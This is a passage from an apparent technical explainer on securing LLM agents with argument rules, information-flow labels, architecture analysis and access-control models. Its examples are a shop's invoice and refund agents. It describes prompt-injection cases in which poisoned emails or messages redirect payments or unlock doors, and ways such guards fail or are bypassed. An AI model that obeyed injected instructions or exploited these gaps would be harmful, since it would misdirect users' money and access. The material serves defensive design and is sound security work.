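Only the last column gives what most people mean by approval. Guard may release a payment only if the clerk has approved that exact combination of order, payee and amount, and nobody has used the approval before. An automaton that is given only the names of actions can't check this, because it can't compare the amount approved with the amount requested. ContrAgent can compare a field of a call with a value stored earlier in the session, so it could check the match if the approval step stored the details.

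The simplest solution is for Guard to store the payment request. Refund submits the payment once, Guard gives it a number and shows its details to the clerk, and the clerk approves that number. Guard then makes the stored payment and deletes the entry. Refund cannot send a second version, so Guard does not need to compare two versions.

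## What if a permitted call is given the wrong data?

A clerk who checks the payee on every stored request will catch many false payments, but a firm that uses an agent to save time will want routine invoices paid without a clerk. The connections don't help with this, because an arrow from the model to the payment tool carries orders for the supplier's account and a thief's account in the same way. About half of the attacks that got past Alhindi's permissions used the payment function that the agent needed anyway.

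A designer can add two things to the description: rules on a call's arguments, and labels that record where each value came from and who may see it. In Acme, both would start as properties of the payment tool's port:

```
Component payment = {
  Port order = {
    Property payee_in    : string = "supplier_list";
    Property payee_trust : string = "trusted";
  };
};
```

Like permissions, these properties have no effect until a program enforces them, and that program has to see the actual call.

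### Rules on arguments

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a rule checker whose rules can limit a call's arguments as well as the tool it uses. For the invoice agent, the rules might be (in simplified notation):

```
allow  pay when payee in [Oakdale, Brill] and amount <= 500
forbid pay when payee == Brill and amount > 200
```

Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no "allow" rule matches. It allows a payment of 300 to Oakdale but blocks payments of 300 to Brill or 5 to a stranger.

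Nobody can write such a list in advance for every task, so an LLM drafts it from the user's request and revises it as the agent learns more. A poisoned email could influence a revision. Progent therefore compares the old rules *P* with the new rules *P*′. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that *P* allows, the revision takes effect automatically only when *A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*). The solver Z3 checks this by searching for a call that *P*′ allows and *P* doesn't. If it finds one, the revision needs approval. In one set of tests, 6% of revisions needed approval.

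This stops an attacker from quietly adding permissions, but a narrower rule can still be wrong. Suppose the clerk says "pay the Oakdale invoice" and the first draft of the rule allows any payee, because the account number is in the invoice. If the invoice is forged, the LLM may narrow the rule to allow only the thief's account, and the solver will accept the change because it only removes permissions. Shi and colleagues say that Progent can't stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs.

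### What Agenra's proofs cover

Agenra is a policy language in which a rule can depend on earlier calls. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, use the example of an agent that must send the public parts of a private report to Alice. They point out that "A Public summary can still be sent to the wrong person." Their policy therefore has three requirements:

- The text must come from a program that removes the private fields.
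- The recipient must match the address that a designated directory lookup returned.
- The agent gets one attempt, which counts even if the mail service fails.

For payments, the payee's account would have to match the one in the firm's supplier directory. An email that gives a different account can't override the directory.

The part of Agenra that checks live calls is written in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs. The main results proved in Lean are:

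- If an argument has an origin rule, the recorded history shows that the value came from the required operation.
- If a policy change passes Agenra's revision check, every sequence of calls that worked under the old policy still works, provided that the tools return the same results.
- A completed search of short workflows finds every forbidden outcome in the supplied model of the tools, up to a chosen number of steps.
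- For a restricted class of policies, nothing derived from a confidential source leaves the system unless it has passed through a trusted release step.

The proofs don't cover the Python code that translates policies and passes calls to the Lean core. They assume that the sources have the right labels, that the tools do only what their declarations list, and that calls run one at a time. They also don't show that the program for removing private fields removes all of them.

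The second result is useful because a wider permission can break a working agent. Suppose a task has one permission to delete file B, followed by one to delete file A. If someone widens the first to cover either file, deleting A uses it up and leaves no permission to delete B. The agent could also delete A twice. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues wrote 51 policy changes to test the check. It certified all 21 that preserved the old workflows and none of the 30 that didn't. A certified change can still be unsafe. For example, raising Alice's limit from one message to two preserves the old workflows but allows a second message.

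The policy also has to include every requirement. The first version of the report policy had no rule about where the text came from, so it would have let unrelated public text go to Alice. The added rule checks only the last step, so an agent could still run the filter on an attacker's text and send the result.

### Combining labels on a payment

A label usually has two parts, a set of people or systems that may read the value and a mark for whether its source is trusted. When an agent combines two values, the result gets the label

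(*R*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*R*₂, *t*₂) = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

Only someone who may read both inputs may read the result, and the result is trusted only if both inputs are. Suppose the clerk asks for this morning's Oakdale invoice to be paid, and the agent takes the account number from the email:

| Value | Source | Readers | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision to pay | Clerk's request | Clerk, bank | Yes |
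| Amount | Order records | Clerk, bank, warehouse | Yes |
| Account number | Email | Clerk, bank, Oakdale | No |
| Whole payment order | All three | Clerk, bank | No |

The bank is allowed to read the order, so nothing secret leaks. But the payment tool requires a trusted payee and refuses the call, even if the account number is genuine.

Taking the account from the supplier list solves this only if the clerk named the supplier. If the agent looked up a name it found in the email, the account it gets back is untrusted too, because the sender chose the entry. An attacker could then get the money sent to the wrong supplier, though not to an account outside the list.

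With an LLM, the invoice agent's decision to pay is untrusted once it has read the email, as well as the account number.

### CaMeL and FIDES

CaMeL avoids this by keeping the email away from the model that makes decisions. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, describe its design, which for an invoice would work like this:

1. A planning model sees only the clerk's request and writes a program: fetch the email, extract the account number, pay.
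2. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and extracts the number.
3. The program passes the number to the payment tool without showing it to the planner.
4. Before the payment, a policy for that tool checks where the number came from and who may receive it.

An instruction in the email can't add a step to the program, but it can still change the number. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* demonstrates this with a smart lock. The owner asked CaMeL to let in a daughter whose ID was in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right steps, but text that an attacker had added to the message replaced the ID, and the attacker got access. A policy that accepted only IDs from trusted sources would have prevented this, but it would also have refused the legitimate request, because the daughter's real ID was in the same message.

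FIDES, from Microsoft, lets the planner continue making decisions as results arrive. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains that the planner keeps a label for its whole conversation. If a tool returns text that is less trusted than the conversation, FIDES stores the text and shows the planner only a variable name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without seeing the text, or have an isolated model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the planner loses access to tools that require a trusted conversation.

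The isolated model's answer can be limited to a fixed form, such as a yes or no on whether an email requests a meeting. A policy may then let the planner act on the answer, because one bit can't contain an instruction. The sender still chooses that bit, so such a policy would be unwise if the question were whether an invoice is genuine.

Costa and colleagues prove that FIDES can stop secret data from being copied to where outsiders can see it. FIDES doesn't prevent outsiders from inferring secrets from the agent's choice of calls. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when the firm's account is overdrawn, the email itself reveals the overdraft.

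### SPA checks the plan first

SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, checks a complete plan before any tool runs. Their example begins on Monday, when an agent saves an invoice containing an attacker's account number. On Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". The planner sees a description of the saved invoice but not its contents, and writes something like this:

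```
invoice = retrieve(saved item 7)          -- untrusted
account = extract account from invoice    -- untrusted
pay(account)                              -- needs trusted
```

The check goes through the plan in order, combining labels as above, and rejects the plan at the third line. It can do so before the values exist because the saved invoice kept its label from Monday and the firm has already declared what each tool accepts and returns. The plan language has only six kinds of step and no free-form code, so the program can determine what every step depends on.

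Steps inside an "if" also take on the label of the condition, so a plan that emails the supplier only if the account is overdrawn would fail when the supplier isn't allowed to know the balance. SPA never gives the planner a second attempt, because its error messages could help turn a bad plan into one that passes.

### Labels on tools and agents

Labelling every value takes work, so SEAgent, the framework in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, labels whole tools, agents and databases instead. It uses mandatory access control, in which a central policy applies to every agent and no agent can change it.

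The framework's January 2026 paper defines privilege escalation relative to the user's request. Let *T*(*q*) be the smallest set of actions, including their arguments, that fulfils request *q*. An agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action outside *T*(*q*), so paying the right bill into the wrong account counts. Because *T*(*q*) is not available to any program in advance, SEAgent approximates it by recording which agents and tools have passed information to each other, then searching for forbidden patterns. One is a path from an unverified agent, through any components in between, to a tool above the lowest sensitivity level.

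In one test, a search agent from an unverified supplier asked a trusted smart-lock agent to open the front door. The search agent had no permission to open it, but the lock agent did. SEAgent found the path from the unverified agent to the lock and blocked the call. This check resembles the earlier search for reachable components, but it covers only information that has passed between components in the current round.

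If no pattern matches, SEAgent allows the call, whereas Progent would block it. A missing rule is therefore more dangerous in SEAgent.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

All four of these systems have results on AgentDojo, the benchmark that Alhindi also used:

| System and model | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, GPT-4o | 39.9% → 1.0% | Little change |
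| FIDES, GPT-4o | 152 → 0 | 70–99% → 41–59%, by task group |
| SEAgent | 39.1% → 0% | Not reported |
| SPA, GPT-5.4 nano | 0.4% → 0% | 53% → 29% |

The first figure is for an agent without the defence, except for SPA, where it is for the same planner with the label check switched off. SPA's fixed plans had already stopped nearly all the attacks. The label check stopped the remaining four but rejected about 53% of all runs. This small gain is a poor measure of labels, because the attack mostly plants instructions to make extra tool calls and hardly tests what labels catch best, such as a false account number in a call that the user wanted.

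The rules were meant to block many of the lost tasks. In the banking group, for instance, users ask the agent to read a file and do what it says. FIDES has to refuse if it can't trust the file, because a forged bill would look the same as a real one.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, argue that these comparisons are unfair to label-based systems because the undefended agent acts without approval, whereas products such as GitHub Copilot ask for approval before most actions that change something. They propose counting the approvals an agent needs instead. Their agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES but tells the planner about the labels and rules. On AgentDojo, it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than existing designs.

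A guard may help less with newer models. Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 5.5 on GitHub tasks with and without Agenra. None of the 18 attacks succeeded in either case, and at medium reasoning effort the model completed all 27 normal tasks both times. With Qwen, a weaker model, 15 of 20 attacks made the unguarded agent send the raw report, but none did when Agenra was used. A simpler guard that the team wrote by hand did equally well.

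### Labels spread

Combining labels can only make them stricter, so over time more data gets labeled secret or untrusted. Researchers call this label creep. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it in teams of agents that remember everything they have seen. They generated thousands of random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using LLMs, and counted how many calls involved sensitive data.

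Teams whose agents could talk directly did best, because no agent in the middle picked up a label while passing on a message. With five agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing everything through a coordinator raised the share of affected calls by about 5 percentage points over the ideal layout, though labels still spread even in that layout. Using more agents also helped, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the number of direct links between all the agents grows quickly as agents are added, and each link needs monitoring.

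### Who may declare data safe?

The remaining option is to allow two kinds of exception. Declassification lets more people read a value, and endorsement marks an untrusted value as trusted. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites a standard way to sort rules for releasing secrets by what is released, who may release it, and where and when they may do so.

Prudentia lets the user endorse data. If an email contains a to-do list with ten actions, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email also hides an eleventh instruction and the user misses it, the user has endorsed that too. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately left out declassification, because whether a secret should be shared usually depends on the call.

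Some systems use an LLM to make exceptions. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a separate model compares the agent's proposed output with the protected records and decides whether to release the output. The reported leakage is very low, but any mistake by that model can leak data. *GIF* (2026) estimates which inputs actually influenced an output, so that labels spread less, and leaves the final decision to a declassifier, which can be an LLM. The approach in *Agent libOS* is safer when a guarantee is needed, because its classifiers can block a release or refer it to someone else but can't permit one.

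Designers can also make an exception by changing a label. SEAgent raised two false alarms in tests on ordinary tasks, both when an agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so an attacker could then use it to reach the same tools.

A new tool may have no label. *APPA* (2026) lets an agent use such a tool but records its output as coming from an unresolved source. It allows a later call only if that call would still pass once somebody supplied the missing label.

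### Before deployment or at the call

For the invoice agent, a check of the description can establish that every payment passes through the program that enforces the rules. It can also confirm that the payee has a rule and that the mailbox is labelled untrusted. It can't determine whether a particular payee will be trusted, because the model reads the mailbox and could put anything it finds there into a payment order. The later questions need more information:

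| When | What a program can settle |
|---|---|
| Before deployment | Whether any payment can avoid the check; whether one fixed set of rules allows more than another |
| After the request, before any tool runs | Whether this plan would give the payment tool an untrusted payee |
| At the call | Whether this account matches the directory; what label it has; whether the agent has any payments left |

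SPA works at the second of these times, and the other systems mostly at the third. A designer can sometimes settle the question earlier by removing the payee argument from the model's call. If the clerk picks the supplier on a screen that the model can't write to, and the payment tool looks up the account itself, the model never supplies a payee. The designer can then tell from the connections, before deployment, that no email can change the account through the model. The supplier list still has to be correct, and the model must have no way to edit it.

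## Does the description match the deployed agent?

Preventing the model from choosing the payee protects the invoice agent only if the deployed agent has this restriction too. If an old version of the payment tool remains installed, an email can still redirect a payment, and no check of the description will detect the old tool.

Let *D* be the set of arrows in the description and *S* the set of arrows in the running system. A result such as "every path to the payment tool goes through the guard" carries over to the running system if

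*S* ⊆ *D*

because removing arrows can't create a path. (The components that the proof relies on must also work as described.) To get *S* inside *D*, engineers can generate the system from the description, recover the description from the system's code, or compare the two once the system is running.

### Generating the system from the description

HAMR, the tool that generates code from architecture descriptions, takes the first approach. Belt, Robby and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Driven Development for the seL4 Microkernel Using the HAMR Framework*, explain how it turns an AADL model into a system for seL4, the kernel that Alhindi used:

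1. Each AADL process becomes a partition with its own memory.
2. Each connection becomes a block of shared memory that the sender can only write and the receiver can only read. seL4 enforces these rights.
3. HAMR generates the code that moves messages through this memory, and a skeleton for each component, which a developer fills in.

According to Belt and colleagues, the finished system has exactly the flows between modelled components that the AADL model has. This wasn't true of systems generated by an earlier tool, Trusted Build, because the receiver of a message could signal back to the sender. An analysis that relied on one-way connections therefore didn't hold for the generated system.

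HAMR's seL4 version also forbids two senders on one port, since they might signal to each other through the shared memory. It would therefore reject the stray line that connects the invoice agent's model directly to the payment tool, even though OSATE accepts it. This is partly luck, because the rule wouldn't catch the connection if the developer gave the payment tool a second port for it.

On a verified kernel, seL4's proofs cover the separation between partitions, and developers can also prove properties of their own code. *Protecting Safety-critical Software Intensive Systems From Malicious Action* (Hatcliff, Robby and Belt, 2025) uses the example of an infant incubator, where one component switches the heater on and off and has a contract stating when it must do so. HAMR copies the contract into the component's skeleton, and the Verus verifier reports an error until the developer's code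 satisfies it. HAMR can also generate tests with random inputs from the contract. *Model-based Development for seL4 Microkit/Rust with Integrated Formal Methods using HAMR* (Hatcliff) describes firewall components built this way, and a guard for an agent would be a similar program.

The code that HAMR itself generates is less certain. More than 140 pages of machine-checked theory define how a generated system should behave, but as of May 2025 only manual inspection connected that theory to the code generator. The generator's correctness matters a lot because developers may write very little of the code themselves. In a simple temperature controller, they wrote 74 of the 17,402 lines, and seL4's build tools then added more. HAMR does produce evidence with each build that the result matches the model, which is a more modest goal than proving the generator correct for every model.

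The match also has limits. HAMR may add a component that isn't in the AADL model, called a pacer, which signals the start of each time frame to the other components. The pacer only sends signals, so it shouldn't open a route between agents. Flows inside a component are a bigger concern. HAMR doesn't enforce them, so someone still has to confirm, for example, that the code of Orders keeps no log of queries.

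Most agents are ordinary Python programs that nobody is going to rewrite for HAMR. A firm could isolate such a program in a virtual machine on seL4, as with the drone's flight planner, but the description would not cover the program's internal connections.

### Recovering the description from code

AgentFlow, which Wang and colleagues published in July 2026, works in the opposite direction, building a description from an agent's source code. This is difficult because a framework can give ordinary code a special meaning. For example, `tools=[send_email]` is ordinary Python that passes a list to a function, but in OpenAI's agent framework it also lets an agent send email. AgentFlow recognises 143 such constructs in five frameworks. It also traces names back to their definitions, so it can detect an approval requirement set where `send_email` is defined.

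From these facts it builds three graphs with the same nodes, which represent agents, prompts, models, tools, memory and policies such as approvals:

- The component graph links each agent to its prompt, model, tools and memory, and each policy to whatever it protects.
- The control-flow graph has an arrow from an agent to every tool or agent that it can start. If a policy protects the target, the arrow goes through the policy.
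- The data-flow graph shows how information can travel through prompts, tool arguments, results, messages and memory. If one agent writes to a store and another reads it, the graph contains a path between them.

AgentFlow looks for risks by searching for a prompt *p*, an agent *a* and a sensitive tool *c* such that data can flow from *p* to *a*, control can pass from *a* to *c*, and *a* can supply the arguments of *c*. As the paper defines it, this search also reports paths that go through an approval. But approvals are nodes in the control-flow graph, so a designer could use the deletion test to find the tools that an agent can use without approval.

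AgentFlow analysed 59 of 60 sample projects and timed out on the other. It found 17 nodes and 28 links in a typical project. Of two older tools, Agent-Wiz typically found four nodes and no links, and Agentic Radar failed on 29 of the projects. AgentFlow found a path from prompts to sensitive tools in 238 programs, or 4.4% of the full collection, and in 129 of them the tool could send data out.

Two members of the team then read the code behind 100 of the reports. They judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the other 27, the path existed but led to something less dangerous, such as a calculator or a read-only database query. So 98 of the 100 reports were correct that a path existed.

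They also read the code of 100 agents that had powerful tools but no reported risk, and found risks in nine of them. Because the sample is small, the true share could be anywhere from about 4% to 16%. That may be good enough for finding bugs, but a clean report that is wrong about one time in eleven can't prove that no path exists. The causes of the missed risks included custom wrappers around commands, and tools that the program attaches while it runs.

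AgentFlow needs Python source code that uses one of the five frameworks it supports. It excludes finished products such as Claude Code and OpenClaw, and agents built on low-code platforms.

The component graph can also produce a bill of materials, a list of what a piece of software contains. Firms use such lists to check whether a newly discovered fault affects them. For an agent, the list needs to include connections, because a program can contain both a mailbox reader and a payment tool without any one agent having both. In a sample of 100 projects, AgentFlow listed 2,295 components and 1,008 links between them. Trusera's tool listed 3,615 items, mostly models and software packages, but no links. Cisco's tool found 22 links.

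AgentSecGraph, the analyser in *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (October 2026), looks for sensitive operations, such as deleting a file, then works backwards to see whether an agent's input could influence them. Its links have names such as "may guard", because finding a check in the code doesn't show that the check is good enough. It found evidence of such influence for 41% of the 23,866 operations and a possible guard for 13%. It found nothing about the privileges any of the code runs with.

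A safety check would have to assume that an agent can influence the remaining 59% too, because the analyser may have missed some links. AgentSecGraph found a link for 84% of the operations that write files but for only 2% of those that control a browser. According to the paper, such differences partly reflect what the analyser can follow. Results also depend on the version of the analyser. On the same code from five projects, an earlier version found 531 operations and a later one 508.

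### Missing arrows and dynamic code

In a search for forbidden paths, a spurious arrow in the recovered description can at worst cause a false alarm, and someone loses an hour finding out that the route doesn't exist. If an arrow is missing, the search may overlook a real forbidden path, and nobody has a reason to investigate. Too many false alarms are also dangerous because people stop reading them, but each one can be checked.

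This applies only to claims that a path is absent. For the claim that a monitor's alert reaches the switch that stops payments, the dangerous error is to include an arrow that the deployed agent lacks. Including a guard that the agent lacks is also dangerous, as when Agentproof wrongly classifies a step called `humanize_reply` as human review.

Code that decides on its connections at run time makes missing arrows hard to rule out. Suppose the refund desk's program contains these lines:

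```
tools  = [registry[name] for name in settings["tools"]]
refund = Agent(name="Refund", tools=tools)
```

The settings file determines which tools Refund gets, and it may be on a different computer from the code. A conservative analyser would draw an arrow from Refund to every tool in the registry. But if plug-ins add tools to the registry, or a remote server supplies the list when the program starts, the analyser can't list all the candidates. If the analyser ignored the line, its graph would show no route to Pay, even if there is one.

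No analyser can answer such questions correctly for every possible program, which is a basic result of computer science. But an analyser can treat anything it doesn't understand as an arrow to an unknown component that might reach everything. The shop could then get a useful result by writing out each agent's tools in the code and forbidding other ways to attach them. Neither AgentFlow nor AgentSecGraph claims to catch every connection, so their graphs are better for finding faults than for proving there are none.

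### Comparing the description with what runs

Software engineers have dealt with this mismatch for decades. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) credits Perry and Wolf with the terms "drift" and "erosion" for the growing gap between a planned architecture and the one programmers build. A method called reflexion models lists the differences between the two. For a safety check, any arrow that appears only in the system breaks the condition *S* ⊆ *D*. Extra arrows in the description are usually harmless. The paper also cites an industrial study in which developers had removed fewer than half of the detected violations four months later.

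An agent scaffold could list each agent's tools, keys and network addresses every time it starts, and refuse to run if any are missing from the description. This would catch a payment tool that someone forgot to describe, and it would also cover tools that a settings file or plug-in had added.

Even when the settings match, the deployed agent may not behave as described. Xia and colleagues studied DeepSeek Harness, a scaffold in which one plug-in can check each file edit against a policy while another requests the operator's approval. The scaffold calls plug-ins in the order they were registered and stops once one gives an answer. The researchers registered the policy plug-in first, then switched it from observing edits to enforcing the policy. The switch registered it again, behind the approval plug-in. When the operator approved a prohibited edit, the scaffold carried it out without checking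 it against the policy.

Turning the approval plug-in off and on again restored the policy check. The active plug-ins and final settings were the same before and after, so comparing settings couldn't have revealed the fault. The configuration file doesn't control the plug-in order, since it listed the policy first but approval came first in all 24 starts for which the team recorded the order.

To show that the scaffold had skipped the policy, the team had to combine the request, the operator's approval, the changed file, and a complete log of policy decisions with no entry for that edit. The entry could have been missing because the log was faulty, so they also checked that the policy was still blocking a forbidden read. Their method is to label a result "unsupported" if the records are inconclusive, instead of assuming that the system behaved correctly.

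A single logged call without a matching arrow in the description proves that the description is wrong. Logs can't show that the description is complete, however, because a connection the agent hasn't used doesn't appear in them. They should therefore supplement the comparison at start-up.

The outside world can also change while the description and the agent stay the same. *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) studies skills, which are packaged capabilities that an agent can load. Its benchmark includes 107 real changes from sources such as package registries and changelogs, along with edits that break nothing, to test whether a monitor raises false alarms. The refund desk's payment provider, for example, might add a function that pays any account. A port labelled "refund the original card" would then describe only part of what the connection can do.

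A limit that exists only as text can change in meaning as agents pass it on. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) gives an example in which permission to inspect files becomes permission to edit a live system's configuration. If the second agent has no port for editing, rewording the permission cannot add one.

### How Resolute ties an argument to a model

An assurance case, such as the one BriefCASE keeps, uses evidence to support small claims and those claims to support larger ones. People usually write it by hand, so it can become outdated when the design changes. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) describes an AADL tool that generates the assurance case from the model instead.

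Their example is a quadcopter whose motor controller should obey only commands from the ground station. The station encrypts its commands, and a component called Decrypt rejects any others. One of the main rules, in simplified notation, is:

```
only_decrypted(x) <=
  forall connections c into x:
    sensor_data(c) or
    ( unalterable(c) and
      ( source(c) = Decrypt or only_decrypted(source(c)) ) )
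```

The symbol `<=` means "holds if". To justify the claim for the motor controller, Resolute traces the controller's connections backwards. The controller gets commands from the navigation component, which gets them from a telemetry component, which gets them from Decrypt. Navigation also receives sensor readings, which the rule allows. Each step becomes a line in the finished argument.

In a second version of the model, a safety controller can send commands to the aircraft without going through Decrypt. The rules are the same, but Resolute can no longer justify the claim. It marks the connection into navigation as the point where the argument fails.

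The real quadcopter's software had loops in its data flow, so a rule that works backwards could run forever. The team replaced it with a rule that amounts to the deletion test. The new rule computes everything an outside message can reach before it passes through Decrypt, then checks that the motor controller isn't in that set.

When Resolute fails to prove a claim, such as that a component's memory is protected, it doesn't treat the claim as false. But "for all connections" covers only the connections in the model, so Resolute doesn't check any that the model leaves out. It also can't check whether the user's rules make sense. Under one example rule, memory counts as protected if the model names seL4 as the operating system, so Alhindi's unverified debug build would satisfy the rule.

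An exported argument will not change when the model does. Anyone who files a copy should therefore record which versions of the model, the rules and the running software it refers to.

### What a case for the refund desk would contain

Suppose the shop wants to argue that Pay sends a refund only after the clerk has approved that exact refund. It would have to support at least these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | When to check again |
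|---|---|---|
| Every described route to Pay goes through Guard | The deletion test | The description changes |
| No agent can write to Guard's settings, or approve a refund except through the clerk | Searches that end at each of Guard's ports | The description changes |
| Guard releases only the stored refund that the clerk approved, and only once | A proof that its code meets its contract | Guard's code or contract changes |
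| Pay accepts orders only from Guard | A review of who holds Pay's key | Someone issues or moves a key |
| The running system has no connections missing from the description | Generation from the description, or a comparison at start-up | Any software, setting or plug-in changes |

The case would also have to state its assumptions:

- The hardware and operating system keep the components apart.
- The screen shows the clerk the refund that Guard is holding, and only the clerk can use the approval button.
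- The bank carries out each order once.

This claim needs no assumption about the model. It holds even if the model service mixes up the two agents' conversations, because that still wouldn't get a payment past Guard. A different claim, such as "no customer sees another customer's order", would need the assumption that the service keeps the conversations separate.

Test evidence needs to include the conditions of the test. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) describes a tool that assembles an assurance argument for a small self-driving car from stored evidence, though a person still has to collect the evidence and judge whether it is sufficient. Tests of the car showed, for example, that the camera worked best in even lighting of 800 to 1,000 lumens. A test of the refund desk's approval screen should likewise record the software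 version and settings.

The last claim in the table is the hardest to support for an ordinary Python agent, since an analyser may miss a tool that the program attaches at run time. The shop can narrow the claim by running the agents in a sandbox that lets them reach only the described components, and storing Pay's key outside it. An undiscovered tool inside the sandbox could then reach Pay only through Guard. The shop would still have to check the sandbox's openings, but there are far fewer of these than connections in the agents' code.

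## What if agents, tools or permissions change while running?

A comparison at start-up covers the refund desk only until something changes. Refund may later start a helper agent, or a developer may add a parcel-tracking service. The searches so far assumed a fixed set of arrows. For a changing system, a program has to work out which arrows the changes could ever add, and whether it can do so depends on which kinds of change the system allows.

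### Can a right leak?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, described a system's rights as an access matrix. This is a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and a set of rights in each cell. Designers write commands that change the table. For agents, one command might be:

```
command share(giver, receiver, tool)
  if own in (giver, tool)
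  then enter call into (receiver, tool)
end
```

A command can require certain rights to be present, then add or delete rights and create or destroy rows and columns. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that lacked it. In the shop, for instance, the question might be whether Reader could ever gain the right to call Pay. Harrison and colleagues advise deleting trusted people from the table first. Otherwise the answer is trivially yes, because the shop's owner can give Reader the right at any time.

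No program can answer this question for every possible set of commands. The proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each square of the tape becomes a row, and the symbol on it becomes a right. Each command carries out one step of the machine, and a certain right appears only if the machine reaches its final state. A program that could always predict whether that right will appear could predict whether any given computation will finish, which is impossible.

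Banning new rows and columns makes the question answerable, but answering it probably takes exponential time. Limiting each command to one operation also makes it answerable, but then no command can both create a file and give its creator rights over it. *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, by Tripunitara and Li, later corrected two errors in the original paper, though its main result stands.

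Harrison and colleagues concluded that designers should study restricted or individual cases. Some realistic cases are manageable. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a myth that the question is undecidable whenever owners can hand out rights. They give an algorithm for one such scheme, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

### How a payment right reaches Reader

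Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, showed that the question becomes easy if the system allows only a few fixed kinds of change. Their take-grant model draws rights as arrows between components. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, gives four rules, where *x* is an agent or other active component and *r* is any right:

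```
take:    if x -t-> y and y -r-> z, add x -r-> z
grant:   if x -g-> y and x -r-> z, add y -r-> z
create:  x makes a new component and gets any rights over it
remove:  x gives up some of its rights
```

Suppose Refund has the right to call Pay, and Reader has only a grant right over Refund. Reader can therefore hand rights to Refund, which sounds harmless. But the payment right can still reach Reader, in four steps that follow one of Snyder's examples:

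| Step | New arrow |
|---|---|
| Reader creates Folder | Reader -t,g-> Folder |
| Reader grants Refund the right g over Folder | Refund -g-> Folder |
| Refund grants Folder the right to call Pay | Folder -pay-> Pay |
| Reader takes that right from Folder | Reader -pay-> Pay |

In a real system, Refund could carry out the third step by saving the password for Pay in a folder that Reader had shared with it. If neither agent could create anything, the right would stay with Refund, because nobody would hold a take right and Reader would have nothing useful to grant.

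In a graph that contains only agents, one agent can obtain a right that another holds if and only if a chain of take and grant arrows connects them, regardless of the arrows' directions. A program can check this with a single search of the graph, even though the agents may create any number of new components. If the graph also contains files or other passive components, the directions of some arrows matter, but the running time is still proportional to the size of the graph.

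Snyder also considers theft, in which the original holder never grants the right to anyone. Reader couldn't steal the payment right, because that would require a take right over Refund. But for LLM agents, the designer should assume that every component will cooperate, since a hijacked Refund may grant anything it can. Snyder shows how to calculate the smallest number of components that must take part, which is two here. An attacker would have to fool both agents, but could do so with one email if Reader copied it into Notes.

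The take-grant search covers only rights. In *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*, Bishop and Snyder (1979) distinguish gaining the right to read something from gaining the information itself, usually as a copy. The shop therefore also needs to search the flow graph.

An agent scaffold can make this kind of analysis possible by allowing only a short, fixed list of changes. If agents or plug-ins can run arbitrary code to rewire the system, the designer again faces the question that no program can answer in general.

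### Changes the designer lists in advance

AADL describes change through modes. In this sketch, which omits the connections, the shop reads mail by day and pays refunds by night:

```
system implementation Refund_Desk.i
  subcomponents
    Clock  : system Clock;
    Notes  : system Notes;
    Reader : system Reader in modes (day);
    Refund : system Refund in modes (night);
  modes
    day   : initial mode;
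    night : mode;
    day   -[Clock.evening]-> night;
    night -[Clock.morning]-> day;
end Refund_Desk.i;
```

The program should combine the arrows from all the modes into one graph, unless every store and conversation starts empty after a switch. Searching each mode separately would miss the most important route. By day, text from Inbox can reach Notes but not Pay, because Refund is off. By night, text in Notes can reach Pay, but text from Inbox can't reach Notes. A customer's message saved in the afternoon can therefore influence a payment at midnight. Combining the arrows also saves work, since ten components with two independent modes each would have 1,024 combinations to search separately.

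Acme originally had no statements for change. An extension called Plastik adds them, as Méhus, Batista and Buisson (2012), in *ACME vs PDDL*, explain with a server that fails and needs replacing. For the refund desk's order database, their example would look like this:

```
On (Orders.failure == true) do {
  Detach look_up.callee from Orders.lookup;
  Remove Orders;
  Component Backup = new OrdersT extended with {
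    Dependencies {
      Attachments { look_up.callee to Backup.lookup; }
    }
  }
}
```

AADL modes and Plastik's `On` statements cover only changes that the designer foresaw. Plastik also accepts unforeseen changes, written as a partial description that a separate program applies. The rules of the system's style limit what may change. For example, a style that allowed only Guard to connect to Pay would stop even an unforeseen tool from connecting to Pay.

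The steps between two safe designs also need checking. Méhus and colleagues use a general planning program to work out how to turn one architecture into another. Without further rules, the plan could briefly connect Refund directly to Pay while replacing Guard. It could also leave extra connections behind, because the planner's goal lists what must be true at the end but doesn't forbid anything else. To prevent this, they check some rules in advance and require every step of the plan to satisfy the others.

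### Delegation that can only remove rights

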